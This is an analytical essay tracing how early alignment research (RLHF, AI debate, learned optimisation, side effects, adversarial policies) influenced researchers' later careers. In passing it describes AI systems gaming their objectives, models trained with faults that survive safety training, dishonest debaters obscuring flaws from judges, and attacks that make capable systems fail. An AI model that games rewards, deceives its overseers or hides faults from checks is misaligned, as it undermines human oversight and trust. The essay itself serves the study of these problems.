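Papers are better evidence than career records of whether an early project influenced later work. The strongest evidence for a direction effect comes from two lines of research. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried on simulated robots and video games in 2017, and which some of them later applied to language models. The other is debate, a 2018 proposal for having AI systems point out each other's mistakes to a human judge.

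In both cases the early work clearly influenced what some of its authors did next. But newcomers to RLHF did much of the later work on it, and the value of debate is still uncertain.

### Learning a goal from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, someone has to supply the score that the system learns to maximise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses tasks for which nobody knows how to write one. It is hard to turn "scramble an egg" into a formula over a robot's sensor readings, and a robot may do well on a crude formula without doing what anyone wanted. But people who can't write the formula can often recognise good behaviour.

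The method runs three processes at the same time. An agent acts in a simulated world. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls it a tie, or declines to compare them. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each moment of behaviour a score. The agent trains on those scores as if they were the real reward, and as its behaviour changes, people compare new clips.

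The reward model turns scores into predictions much as Elo ratings predict the results of chess games. Write R(A) for the sum of the scores across clip A, and R(B) for the sum across clip B. The predicted chance that a person prefers A is a logistic function of the difference between them:

**P(A over B) = e^R(A) ÷ [e^R(A) + e^R(B)] = 1 ÷ [1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))]**

Training adjusts the reward model to make this loss as small as possible, summed over all the comparisons so far:

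**Loss = −Σ [m log P(A over B) + (1 − m) log P(B over A)]**

Here *m* is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B, and ½ for a tie. If the model scores A two points above B, it predicts an 88% chance that the person will choose A. The comparison then adds 0.13 to the loss if they choose A and 2.13 if they choose B, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. Because people make errors even when the better clip is obvious, the researchers also assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random.

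"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested its method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. People spent between half an hour and five hours giving feedback on each. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The agent never got past the first level of Q*bert. In the driving game Enduro, it beat an agent trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars. The team also taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of someone's time.

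One failure mattered for the later work. When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start, rather than throughout training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. A Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

Christiano and colleagues wrote that they followed the same basic approach as Riad Akrour's work of 2012 and 2014, and collected feedback much as Aaron Wilson and others had in 2012. They also noted that their method could be seen as a special case of a framework that Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two Berkeley colleagues had published the year before. Their contribution was to make learning from human preferences work with deep neural networks, on much harder tasks and with a reasonable amount of human time.

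### From video games to summaries

Two years later, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) replaced the game-playing agent with a version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. Three of them, Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, had worked on the 2017 paper. The others were Daniel Ziegler, Nisan Stiennon, Jeffrey Wu, Alec Radford and Geoffrey Irving. Radford was one of the two main people behind OpenAI's first GPT model, and Irving had worked with Leike and Amodei on a 2018 paper about learning Atari games from human preferences.

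The procedure was the same as before. People made choices, a reward model learned to predict them, and reinforcement learning trained the system on the predicted reward. People now chose the best of four pieces of text, so the formula had four terms on the bottom instead of two. The main addition was a penalty for moving too far from the original language model:

**Training score = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) ÷ ρ(y|x)]**

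In this formula, r(x, y) is the reward model's score for text *y* in reply to prompt *x*. The new model produces *y* with probability π(y|x), and the original model with probability ρ(y|x). β sets the strength of the penalty, which lowers a text's score if training has made that text much more likely. Without the penalty, a model that was supposed to write cheerful prose produced strings like "easily easily easily". The team took the idea from Natasha Jaques and her colleagues, who had used it for music and dialogue.

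People preferred the cheerful story continuations of a model trained on only 5,000 comparisons to those of the original model 88% of the time. Training worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 comparisons, the model had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from Reddit posts 71% of the time and from news articles 98% of the time. The hired labellers still preferred these summaries to human-written ones, perhaps because a copied sentence is quick to check. The researchers concluded that the labellers had not been judging the kind of quality the model was supposed to learn.

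*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) dealt with this problem directly. Christiano led the team, and six of its nine members had worked on the 2019 paper. The team used larger models, with up to 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and collected comparisons in large batches, as the 2019 paper had recommended. They also worked closely with the labellers, answering their questions in a shared chat room. The labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

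The reward model used the same logistic loss as in 2017, with a summary in place of each clip. The results were much better this time. Labellers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original Reddit posters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. The team also found that training a model too hard for high reward eventually made its summaries worse, until the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences. This finding is relevant to alignment as well as to summaries, and is a more general form of the problem with Pong.

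### InstructGPT and Sparrow

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to written instructions of almost any kind. Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike led the team. Leike had moved from DeepMind to OpenAI the year before. Christiano was one of the main authors, though he had left for the Alignment Research Center before the paper came out.

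Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3, its large language model at the time, to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings and used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to give answers that the reward model scored highly. This method closely followed the 2019 and 2020 papers. The new elements were a broader range of tasks, many of which came from OpenAI's customers, and a way of mixing in some of the original training so that the model lost less of its ability on standard language tests.

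The best-known result is that labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This shows the combined effect of all the human feedback, but not how much of it came from the reward model, because the GPT-3 in this comparison had not been trained on the contractors' examples either. Richard Ngo writes in *What just happened?* that it had, which does not match the InstructGPT paper. The difference matters to the dispute over how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3's prompt included a few examples.

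DeepMind had a similar project called Sparrow, a dialogue model also fine-tuned with RLHF. According to Ngo, Irving led the work. He had been an author of the 2019 paper at OpenAI, so he took the method with him to DeepMind. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes how Sparrow could also search Google before answering. The results could appear beside its reply as evidence, so people could check the answer against them.

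### Whether language models were already the aim

Christiano later wrote that by 2017 he expected RLHF to work pretty well with language models, and that this expectation affected his research priorities and his discussions inside OpenAI. If he is right, the Atari games were practice for later work he had already planned.

The published record from 2017 neither confirms this nor rules it out. The paper is about robots and games, and Christiano and his coauthors hoped to apply reinforcement learning to complex real-world tasks. Christiano concedes that his public writing didn't make the expectation clear. He cites a 2015 post as evidence that he expected agents made from language models to work well, but that is a different prediction. In another early post, he argued for work on "prosaic" AI, which would reach human level without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. Someone with that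 view would be ready to study whatever deep learning produced, but the argument isn't specific to language models.

Some of his later writing also suggests otherwise. He says that in 2018 and 2019 he mainly pictured systems that would use most of their computing power for reinforcement learning, like AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that mastered board games by playing against itself. He has since said he was wrong. So he may well have expected RLHF to work on language models without expecting language models to become the main kind of AI.

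The evidence is much firmer from 2018 onward. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei named natural-language debate as their eventual goal, but thought dialogue systems were still far too weak for it. A year later, Ziegler and colleagues wrote that feedback on language was a step towards debate and similar methods, because people use language to communicate complex ideas. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a language model strong enough to hold a real conversation about human values and to take feedback from people. Ngo quotes this remark from Hao's book *Empire of AI*.

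These records show that Christiano, Amodei and Irving planned to use human feedback on language at least three years before InstructGPT, so they didn't make up the connection afterwards. But the first clear record of the plan is from the year after the Atari experiments, and it can't show that the experiments began as part of the plan.

Leike had worked on the same experiments as Christiano, but in 2019 he was still at DeepMind, where Ngo recalls working with him and Miljan Martic on characters in virtual worlds that would follow written instructions. The few people at DeepMind who thought seriously about human-level AI mostly believed that it would need a body, even a simulated one. Leike did his best-known work applying RLHF to large language models after he moved to OpenAI. The 2017 project had given him the method, but he also needed colleagues who were building language models and wanted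 to use it on them.

RLHF therefore looks like a real direction effect for Christiano, Amodei, Irving and Leike, though Irving joined this line of work only in 2018. The shared method is the most persuasive evidence. The comparisons, the reward model and the loss all carried over from games to text, and these researchers used them on large language models before that was common. They also kept working with one another and on the same problem, which was how to train a system towards a goal that people can recognise but can't write down. Ouyang and colleagues cited Leike's 2018 agenda on reward modelling when they explained their aim.

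### What the newcomers contributed

Several important contributors to the language-model papers did not work on the 2017 experiments. For each later paper, the table counts the authors who had worked on the 2017 paper and those who were new to this series, which excludes the 2018 Atari paper.

| Paper | Authors | Also on the 2017 paper | New to the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
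| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | 20 | 2 | 15 |

Of the nine primary authors named in the 2022 paper, only Christiano and Leike had worked on the first experiment. Long Ouyang joined for the summarisation paper and was the first author of the 2022 paper. Lowe worked full-time on the summarisation project for most of its duration, then led the InstructGPT team with Leike. Before that, he had written a 2016 paper with Yoshua Bengio and others on reinforcement learning for generating text. John Schulman, whose reinforcement learning algorithm all three language papers used, worked mainly on reinforcement learning in general.

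A good engineer with ordinary training in machine learning could join the project and be doing some of its most important work within two years. We might expect newcomers to have struggled if the early post had given Christiano or Leike rare technical skills that the newcomers lacked, so this is evidence against a large skill effect, at least for this kind of research.

Ouyang and Lowe's success is weaker evidence against a direction effect, because they joined a team that Christiano led, after he and his colleagues had chosen the problem and made most of the early mistakes. It shows that other people could carry out the plan well, but not that they would have come up with it. We also can't tell from author lists who had the important ideas. Stiennon and colleagues thanked Irving for guidance on earlier versions of their project and Beth Barnes for help with hiring labellers, though neither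 was an author.

#### Researchers outside OpenAI

People who never worked on these teams are a better comparison. In September 2019, the same month as Ziegler and colleagues' GPT-2 paper, Böhm and colleagues published a system that learned a reward from about 2,500 human-rated news summaries and then trained a summariser on it. Ziegler and colleagues described this as concurrent work that examined one set of news articles more closely, while their own work covered more tasks at a larger scale. Khanh Nguyen and others had used real or simulated human feedback to train dialogue and translation systems.

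It therefore seems likely that somebody would have trained language models on human preferences by about 2019 even if Christiano's team had not. OpenAI's team applied the method to larger and more general models, and kept working until it could handle everyday instructions. Nobody knows how much sooner this happened because of them, but a year or two seems more plausible to me than five, given how many people were already close to the idea.

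However, the outsiders could have read the 2017 paper. If they took the idea from it, the early project influenced later work through publication rather than through the people it trained. That would be a good argument for funding the research, but it would lend little support to the human-capital defence.

#### What Irving took to DeepMind

Irving's move to DeepMind is the best evidence that a researcher could bring something beyond what was in published papers. DeepMind already employed Leike, Martic and Shane Legg, who had worked on the 2017 experiments, and anyone there could read what OpenAI had published about GPT-2. Even so, Ngo writes that the company paid relatively little attention to language models until Irving arrived. Ngo's account draws partly on Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, in which Irving tells his new colleagues that they are falling behind. Demis Hassabis,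 who ran DeepMind, thought that language was of limited use without experience of the world. Irving replied that language already holds the knowledge of people who have that experience. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and Sparrow followed.

This is strong evidence that Irving changed what DeepMind did, but it is less clear that his alignment research was the reason. According to Mallaby, he knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. His colleagues would probably have listened to anyone who knew that, even someone who had never worked on safety. Whether bringing DeepMind into the race was good for safety is a separate question.

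The RLHF work took place at DeepMind and OpenAI, so philanthropists can claim at most part of the credit for it.

### How debate was supposed to work

RLHF depends on people being able to tell which of two results is better. That is easy enough with backflips but much harder with a proof thousands of pages long. Irving and colleagues designed debate for tasks where people have trouble judging the results directly.

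In debate, two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge decides which system said the most true and useful things. Each system is trained only to win. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may be true of some questions and judges and false of others.

"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. A full comparison would be very long, but the judge only has to follow one line of argument to a point that is easy to settle. If both debaters are good enough, the path they take is evidence about all the arguments they left out.

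Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, gives a more exact version of this. Suppose the judge is a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If a single adviser offers an answer with evidence, the judge can settle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check. A debate about question *q* has more layers:

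**There is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ … such that H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) accepts**

Each *x* is one statement in the debate. The first debater wins if it has an opening statement that it can defend against every possible reply. With perfect play and a polynomial number of turns, debate covers PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists widely believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

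A weak judge could settle a debate about how many primes there are below some enormous number. One debater states the total and how many of the primes fall in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the other debater points to that half. They keep splitting the range until they disagree about a single number, which is all the judge has to test. "AI Safety via Debate" describes this as only an analogy, since people are not polynomial-time programs and no AI system plays perfectly.

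#### The first experiment

The first test used pictures of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole picture, but the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, which it had to choose at the start and stick to. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time.

| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Honest debater wins | Honest debater wins if the liar can change its story |
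|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The first two columns of results aren't quite comparable, because the judge working alone had to pick from ten digits, but in a debate it chose between only two. On the other hand, the liar got the benefit of whichever of the nine possible lies worked best. The last column shows that a liar who could adapt to each new pixel was much harder to catch, which is why the commitment mattered so much.

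This was a reasonable first test of the game, but it showed very little about the situation debate was meant for. A search program, rather than trained debaters, chose the pixels by trying out moves on the judge. The test involved no language and no human judge, though the researchers also built a website where people could argue over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog. They played it informally and found lying extremely difficult. They also worried that human judges might simply believe whatever they had believed before the debate.

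### Irving's return to debate

The 2019 GPT-2 paper described human feedback on language as a step towards debate, even though Irving's next projects look like a departure from it. Others continued working on debate in the meantime. Barnes and Christiano published a progress report in February 2020, and a forum post that December described the "obfuscated arguments" problem, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument so complicated that the honest debater can't find the flaw.

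Irving came back to the theory while he was still at DeepMind. The original proposal had assumed that the honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real system could do, and that the simulated system was deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest one that takes exponentially many, and the method also works for systems that involve chance.

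This is about the best evidence of a direction effect we could expect. According to a footnote in the 2018 paper, its method for checking simulations worked only for deterministic ones. Five years later, at a different company, Irving was working on that specific problem. Few people would have been led to it by a general interest in AI safety.

He continued this work at the UK AI Security Institute, where he and three others co-wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Another paper that year, with Brown-Cohen and Piliouras, proposed a form of debate meant to avoid the obfuscation problem. He also wrote a forum post on debate with Simon Marshall. He, Brown-Cohen, Piliouras and Marshall later co-wrote *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) with others.

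The problem and the method both carried over from 2018, and the original paper set out plans for further work, but most of the collaborators did not stay with debate. Amodei went on to run Anthropic, and Christiano worked on debate for a while before turning to other things. Only one of the three original authors made debate a long-term subject, which shows that the same project can affect its authors very differently.

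Newcomers mattered here as well. Ilan Newman, a co-author of the 2026 paper, published a result in communication complexity in 1991 that the paper cites, so he didn't need an early alignment job to learn the mathematics. But he and the other recent co-authors were working on a question that Irving had helped to pose. Unlike RLHF, debate does not seem to have been something that several other groups were about to invent. I expect much less of this theory would exist if Irving had left the subject after 2018.

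### Whether the next step "never came"

Ngo is much more pessimistic. In *What just happened?*, he recalls that Christiano, Irving and Leike defended RLHF as a first step towards scalable oversight, meaning methods that would let people judge AI work they couldn't check unaided. He writes that, to a first approximation, the next step "never came". Irving had proposed debate for that step, Leike had proposed recursive reward modelling, and Christiano had proposed iterated amplification, which would combine many copies of a limited but safe system into a more capable one.

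He argues that the engineering diverged from the theories almost immediately. He thinks someone far-sighted who cared only about making AI more capable would have done much the same work on RLHF. In his account, Anthropic then handed more and more of the checking to AI systems without developing a principled way for people to verify the results.

Research on scalable oversight has continued. Irving has been an author of several papers on debate since 2023, and other people are working on it too. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) came out of a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute. Ziegler and colleagues noted some early practical evidence from Ethan Perez and others, who found in 2019 that a kind of debate helped question-answering systems to generalise, as long as the debaters quoted from a source text.

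But Ngo's complaint is mainly about what the companies did, and he has a stronger case there. RLHF went from Atari games to a broadly useful language model in under five years. Seven years after the first debate paper, Irving and his co-authors were still offering a sketch of how debate might support a safety case. The new protocols and theorems are progress, but debate is still far from routine use in supervising the most capable models. Supporters could fairly reply that no one could test debate properly without strong language models, which arrived only recently.

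Debate may also turn out not to work with human judges, a worry that Irving and his co-authors raised at the start. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) returns to that worry and concludes that judges' biases do compromise debate. The study used language models to write debating turns in which the facts and the conclusion stayed fixed while the reasoning that connected them changed, which helps to separate the content of an argument from its presentation.

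These two cases complicate the human-capital defence. Debate is probably a better example than RLHF of an early project setting the direction of someone's career, because fewer people would have reached the same problem without it. But it was RLHF that changed how companies train language models. If debate never becomes practical, the early project will have led Irving to spend years on a problem that was worth less than it seemed, and a funder would have to count that against the return.

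## Case histories of researchers who kept a question or changed subject

RLHF and debate each led to a series of papers, and some of the original authors also worked on the later ones. Most early alignment projects are harder to trace through later papers. A researcher may keep the same question for years while completely changing how they study it, or drop the early subject so completely that only a biography on a website links it to their later work.

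This section covers seven of the twelve researchers in the table above. They were included in the table because they became well known. Six of them published early work that we can compare with their later work, using the four tests described earlier: a shared problem, a shared method, shared collaborators, and a plan recorded at the time.

### Hubinger and learned goals

Training a neural network means searching for parameter settings that score well on an objective. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what would happen if this search found a network that ran a search of its own. MIRI supported the work, and Scott Garrabrant, an agent foundations researcher there, was one of the five authors.

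They defined an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented within the system. The person who designed a bottle cap was an optimiser, but the cap itself isn't, because it keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything.

If training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, the network has its own objective, as well as the one programmers chose to guide the training. Nobody chooses the network's objective, which is whatever happened to produce good scores. Hubinger and colleagues called the gap between the programmers' intentions and the training objective the outer alignment problem, and the gap between the training objective and the network's own objective the inner alignment problem.

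Their simplest example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door is red:

**Training objective = 1 if the agent reaches a door, 0 otherwise**

**Possible learned objective = 1 if the agent reaches something red, 0 otherwise**

The two objectives always give the same score in the training mazes, so good results don't show which one the agent has learned. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects, the agent may ignore the doors and go to a red object, while navigating as well as it did in training.

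Training can settle on the wrong objective partly because a stand-in can be simpler to describe and take less computation to act on. Evolution selects organisms for passing on their genes, but a child avoids stubbing a toe because it hurts. A child whose only goal was to pass on genes would first have to work out that the injury slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later.

Programmers could add mazes in which the two objectives require different behavior. But if training finds shorter objectives more easily, the number of rivals to rule out grows exponentially with the length of the intended objective. There are 2ⁿ − 1 binary descriptions shorter than *n* bits, or 1,023 for an objective of ten bits and 1,048,575 for one of twenty. A single new maze may eliminate many rivals at once, so the task could be much easier than ruling them out one at a time, although human values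 presumably take far more than twenty bits to describe.

All this was argument rather than experiment. Hubinger and colleagues admitted that nobody understood what conditions lead training to produce an optimiser, and wrote that knowing them would help people predict and discourage the problem.

#### The experiments at Anthropic

Hubinger later moved to Anthropic and took up the question with language models. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* proposes building models with known faults in order to study them, much as biologists give mice a disease to test treatments. In episode 39 (2024) of AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety research, Hubinger says he wrote the proposal with Ethan Perez, Nicholas Schiefer and others.

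In the plan, Hubinger and his co-authors grade these demonstrations by how realistic they are. In the least realistic, researchers train the fault into a model directly, which shows only that a model can have it. In the most realistic, the fault appears even though the developers designed the training to prevent it. They also wanted to measure how features of the training, such as how often it rewards the wrong behaviour, affect the chance that a fault appears. This is close to what the 2019 paper had said was missing.

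The link to the early project is unusually explicit, because *Model Organisms of Misalignment* lists two failures to recreate in models and cites the 2019 paper for one of them. Hubinger's team has since reported that some faults it trained into models survived standard safety training, most reliably in the largest models. Anthropic was still testing its methods on deliberately faulty models in November 2025, according to its *Alignment Science Blog*.

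The later work addressed the same problem as the early paper, and the problem was specific enough for the match to be meaningful. The method changed from conceptual work to training runs, and the team changed too, since neither Perez nor Schiefer was an author in 2019. The early paper identified a gap in knowledge that the later experiments addressed, but it did not include a plan for those experiments.

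Someone else might have done the same. The other failure on the list comes from a 2022 essay by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, so similar worries were circulating outside MIRI. On the other hand, *Model Organisms of Misalignment* calls it surprising that almost nobody was working on such demonstrations, though it is also a recruitment notice and may overstate the neglect. Still, Hubinger probably made these experiments happen sooner, and without the 2019 project he might well have worked on something else.

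His present job is broader than that project, and someone could do it well without having thought about red doors. MATS's *Evan Hubinger* describes him as head of Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic. According to *introducing alignment stress testing at anthropic*, the team checks whether the company's safety evaluations and commitments would be enough for the risks they are meant to address.

### Krakovna and badly stated goals

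Victoria Krakovna's early work at DeepMind dealt with badly stated objectives. In 2018 she began a public list of examples of specification gaming, in which a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers intended. In a well-known example, an agent in a boat-racing game circles to hit the same targets for points and never finishes the race.

In 2022 she and Rohin Shah, by then also at DeepMind, co-wrote a paper with others on goal misgeneralisation, in which the stated objective is fine but the system learns a different one, as in the red-door maze. The problem is closely related to specification gaming, and the paper used some of the same method, since it too relied partly on collecting examples, including one from a language model.

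The link is real but not distinctive. Many machine learning researchers noticed their agents cheating, so Krakovna could fill a list with other people's examples. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* takes it as settled that systems exploit obviously flawed objectives, but leaves open whether models trained on human feedback do anything similar. Researchers would probably have asked that question without Krakovna's list, though it must have saved them some time.

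### Shah and the unbroken vase

Krakovna had also worked on side effects. For example, a robot told to reach a door may break a vase on the way if its instructions don't mention the vase. Her method, relative reachability, compares the robot's action with doing nothing, and penalises the action if it makes other states of the world harder to reach. A broken vase can't be restored, so the robot walks round it. However, the method also penalises irreversible changes that people want.

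In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared their approach with her method. Shah was then at CHAI. They reasoned that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a robot can learn about their preferences by looking around. If someone has been walking around a room for a while and a vase in the middle is still intact, that person has probably been avoiding it.

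The robot considers every past that could have led to the present scene:

**P(present state | preferences) = Σ P(past and present state | preferences)**

The sum runs over all the possible pasts. The robot then looks for the preferences that make the present state most likely, assuming that the person usually chose the better action but sometimes slipped. It adds what it has inferred to its instructions. Shah and colleagues tried this in small simulated worlds, with these results:

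| Test | Following instructions alone | Relative reachability | Inferring preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase near the path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase and a moving toy train | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pick apples without being told to | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep the train in batteries, when told to | Succeeds | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
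| Keep the train in batteries, when not told to | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase far from where the person walked | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |

In the apple test, the method let a robot with no instructions see apples in a basket and infer that someone wanted them there. The method was limited in the last test because the person would never have gone near the distant vase. The robot could therefore learn nothing about her wishes from finding the vase intact, and it broke it.

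The researchers called it unrealistic to assume that the robot knew exactly how its world worked and that people had chosen in advance which features it would consider. They hoped to relax both assumptions. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) did so by having neural networks learn the features and simulate people's actions backwards in time. The system could reproduce a simulated robot's skill after seeing a single snapshot of it. An intervening paper, *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), treated the state of the world as one of several kinds of evidence about what people want, alongside direct rewards and punishments.

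Shah's work between 2019 and 2021 passes all four tests. The problem and the basic method stayed the same, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan co-authored both papers, and the 2019 paper had announced the next step. But this line of research led to simulated robots. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people want, such as keeping their vases intact, so inferring these preferences from how a room is arranged has become less urgent.

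Shah now leads research on a much wider set of problems at Google DeepMind. He still works on getting systems to do what people want, but so does nearly everyone in alignment. Dragan also went to the company, so some of the people around him are the same. CHAI may have made Shah a better researcher or helped him get the job, but this project doesn't seem to have determined what he worked on afterwards.

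### Evans and human error

Owain Evans, who was at FHI, also began with the problem of inferring what people want. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) starts from the observation that people make systematic mistakes. A program that doesn't account for these mistakes will infer from someone's daily smoking that he wants to smoke, even if he is desperate to quit.

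One source of such mistakes is that people give too much weight to the immediate future. A standard model of this discounts a reward according to how long someone has to wait for it:

**Present value = reward ÷ (1 + k × delay)**

Here *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 1 and the delay is in days, $100 today is worth $100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only $55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 on day 30 is worth $3.23 today, and $110 on day 31 is worth $3.44. The person plans to wait for the $110, then takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

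In the main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. Beth has similar tastes but knows herself better, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Evans and his colleagues wrote programs that plan like Alice or Beth, then worked backwards from a route to the combinations of tastes, beliefs and weaknesses that could explain it. For someone who chose doughnuts on two trips out of three, the model still gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. The researchers also asked 120 people to explain Alice's and Beth's routes, and the explanation people favoured, temptation, matched the model's.

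Evans's FHI colleague Stuart Armstrong helped to establish a basic limit of this approach. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) reports a formal result by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot show both what an agent wants and how rational it is, without added assumptions about what it ought to want. A man who keeps eating doughnuts, for example, may love them or may be bad at resisting them. This result would be a decent reason to change subject, though it may not have been Evans's.

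By 2021 he was testing language models. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, in 38 categories including health, law and finance, that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models generally did worst, perhaps because they had become better at reproducing common falsehoods from their training text.

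The 2015 paper may not have led to TruthfulQA. It gives social networks as an example of its uses and does not propose anything like TruthfulQA, which had different co-authors and does not use the earlier mathematics. Someone who didn't know Alice could easily have thought of asking a language model about popular myths. The two projects do share the premise that human behaviour is full of errors and that a machine which takes it at face value will go wrong. Both also compare a program's answers with those of ordinary people, so a habit of experiment may have carried over.

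Evans has since moved even further, to work that has little to do with inferring preferences. In 2025 he and others described emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. FHI seems to have given Evans the time and freedom to change subjects, which is a benefit of a research post but not a direction effect.

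### Gleave and the opponent that falls over

Adam Gleave's early project at CHAI has a closer successor. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues studied whether an attacker could beat a well-trained AI player by exploiting its weaknesses rather than by playing well. Earlier researchers had fooled neural networks by altering their input images. Gleave's attacker could change what the victim saw only by moving its own body.

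Gleave and colleagues trained attackers to beat already trained opponents in two-player games between simulated robots. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The attacker played the blocker, and the runner's program stayed fixed, so the attacker faced an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the runner was part of the environment. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the runner's training, and learned to collapse on the ground in a contorted position. The runner usually fell over or wandered about, even though nobody was standing in its way. The attacker won 86% of the games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

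A further experiment showed why this worked. When the researchers hid the opponent's position from the runner, the runner beat the attacker 99% of the time, though it did worse against a normal blocker. A blocker that did nothing won less than 1% of games, so the attacker was winning through particular poses that confused the runner. Extra training protected the runner from that attacker, but the researchers could then train a new attacker that beat it.

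In 2022 Gleave and colleagues, including three of his 2019 co-authors, used a similar attack to beat KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human player. FAR.AI, which Gleave runs, has since tested how well language models resist attacks. Throughout, the problem has been much the same, to find the input that makes an apparently capable system fail. The general approach of using training or search to find that input has also continued, although the language-model team was largely new. The 2019 paper had also suggested using such attackers to make systems more robust, which at least hinted at where the work might go.

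The early project probably did steer Gleave towards attacking machine learning systems, but the subject was already busy when he took it up, and he could have learned the craft in many academic laboratories. Many computer security researchers also began attacking language models as soon as the models became popular. His case is therefore weaker evidence of a direction effect than it first appears.

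### Leike's doctorate

Jan Leike changed subject more sharply than any of the others. In his 2016 doctoral thesis at the Australian National University, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, he studied ideal agents that could learn to act in almost any world. The best known is AIXI, which his supervisor Marcus Hutter devised and which no real computer could run. It considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

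Much of the thesis is about what goes wrong even with unlimited computing power. AIXI's behaviour depends on its prior, the probabilities it gives to environments before it has seen anything. Suppose the most total reward it can ever get is 1, and it starts out 99% sure that leaving a certain routine will mean zero reward for ever. Leaving is then worth at most 0.01. If the agent expects even slightly more than that from the routine, it will stick to it and never find out that its belief was wrong.

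Leike found that another strategy, Thompson sampling, avoids this trap. The agent repeatedly picks an environment at random, in proportion to how likely it seems, and acts for a while as if it were the true one. Over time its performance approaches the best possible, provided the true environment is among the candidates.

He gave safety as a reason for this work. He argued that nobody knew how human-level AI would come about, so researchers worried about it should assume as little as possible. He compared his work to Claude Shannon's 1950 paper, which explained how a computer could play chess in principle, decades before one beat the world champion. Yet in 2017 he was training agents on people's comparisons of video clips, a far more practical approach that assumed much more about how AI would develop.

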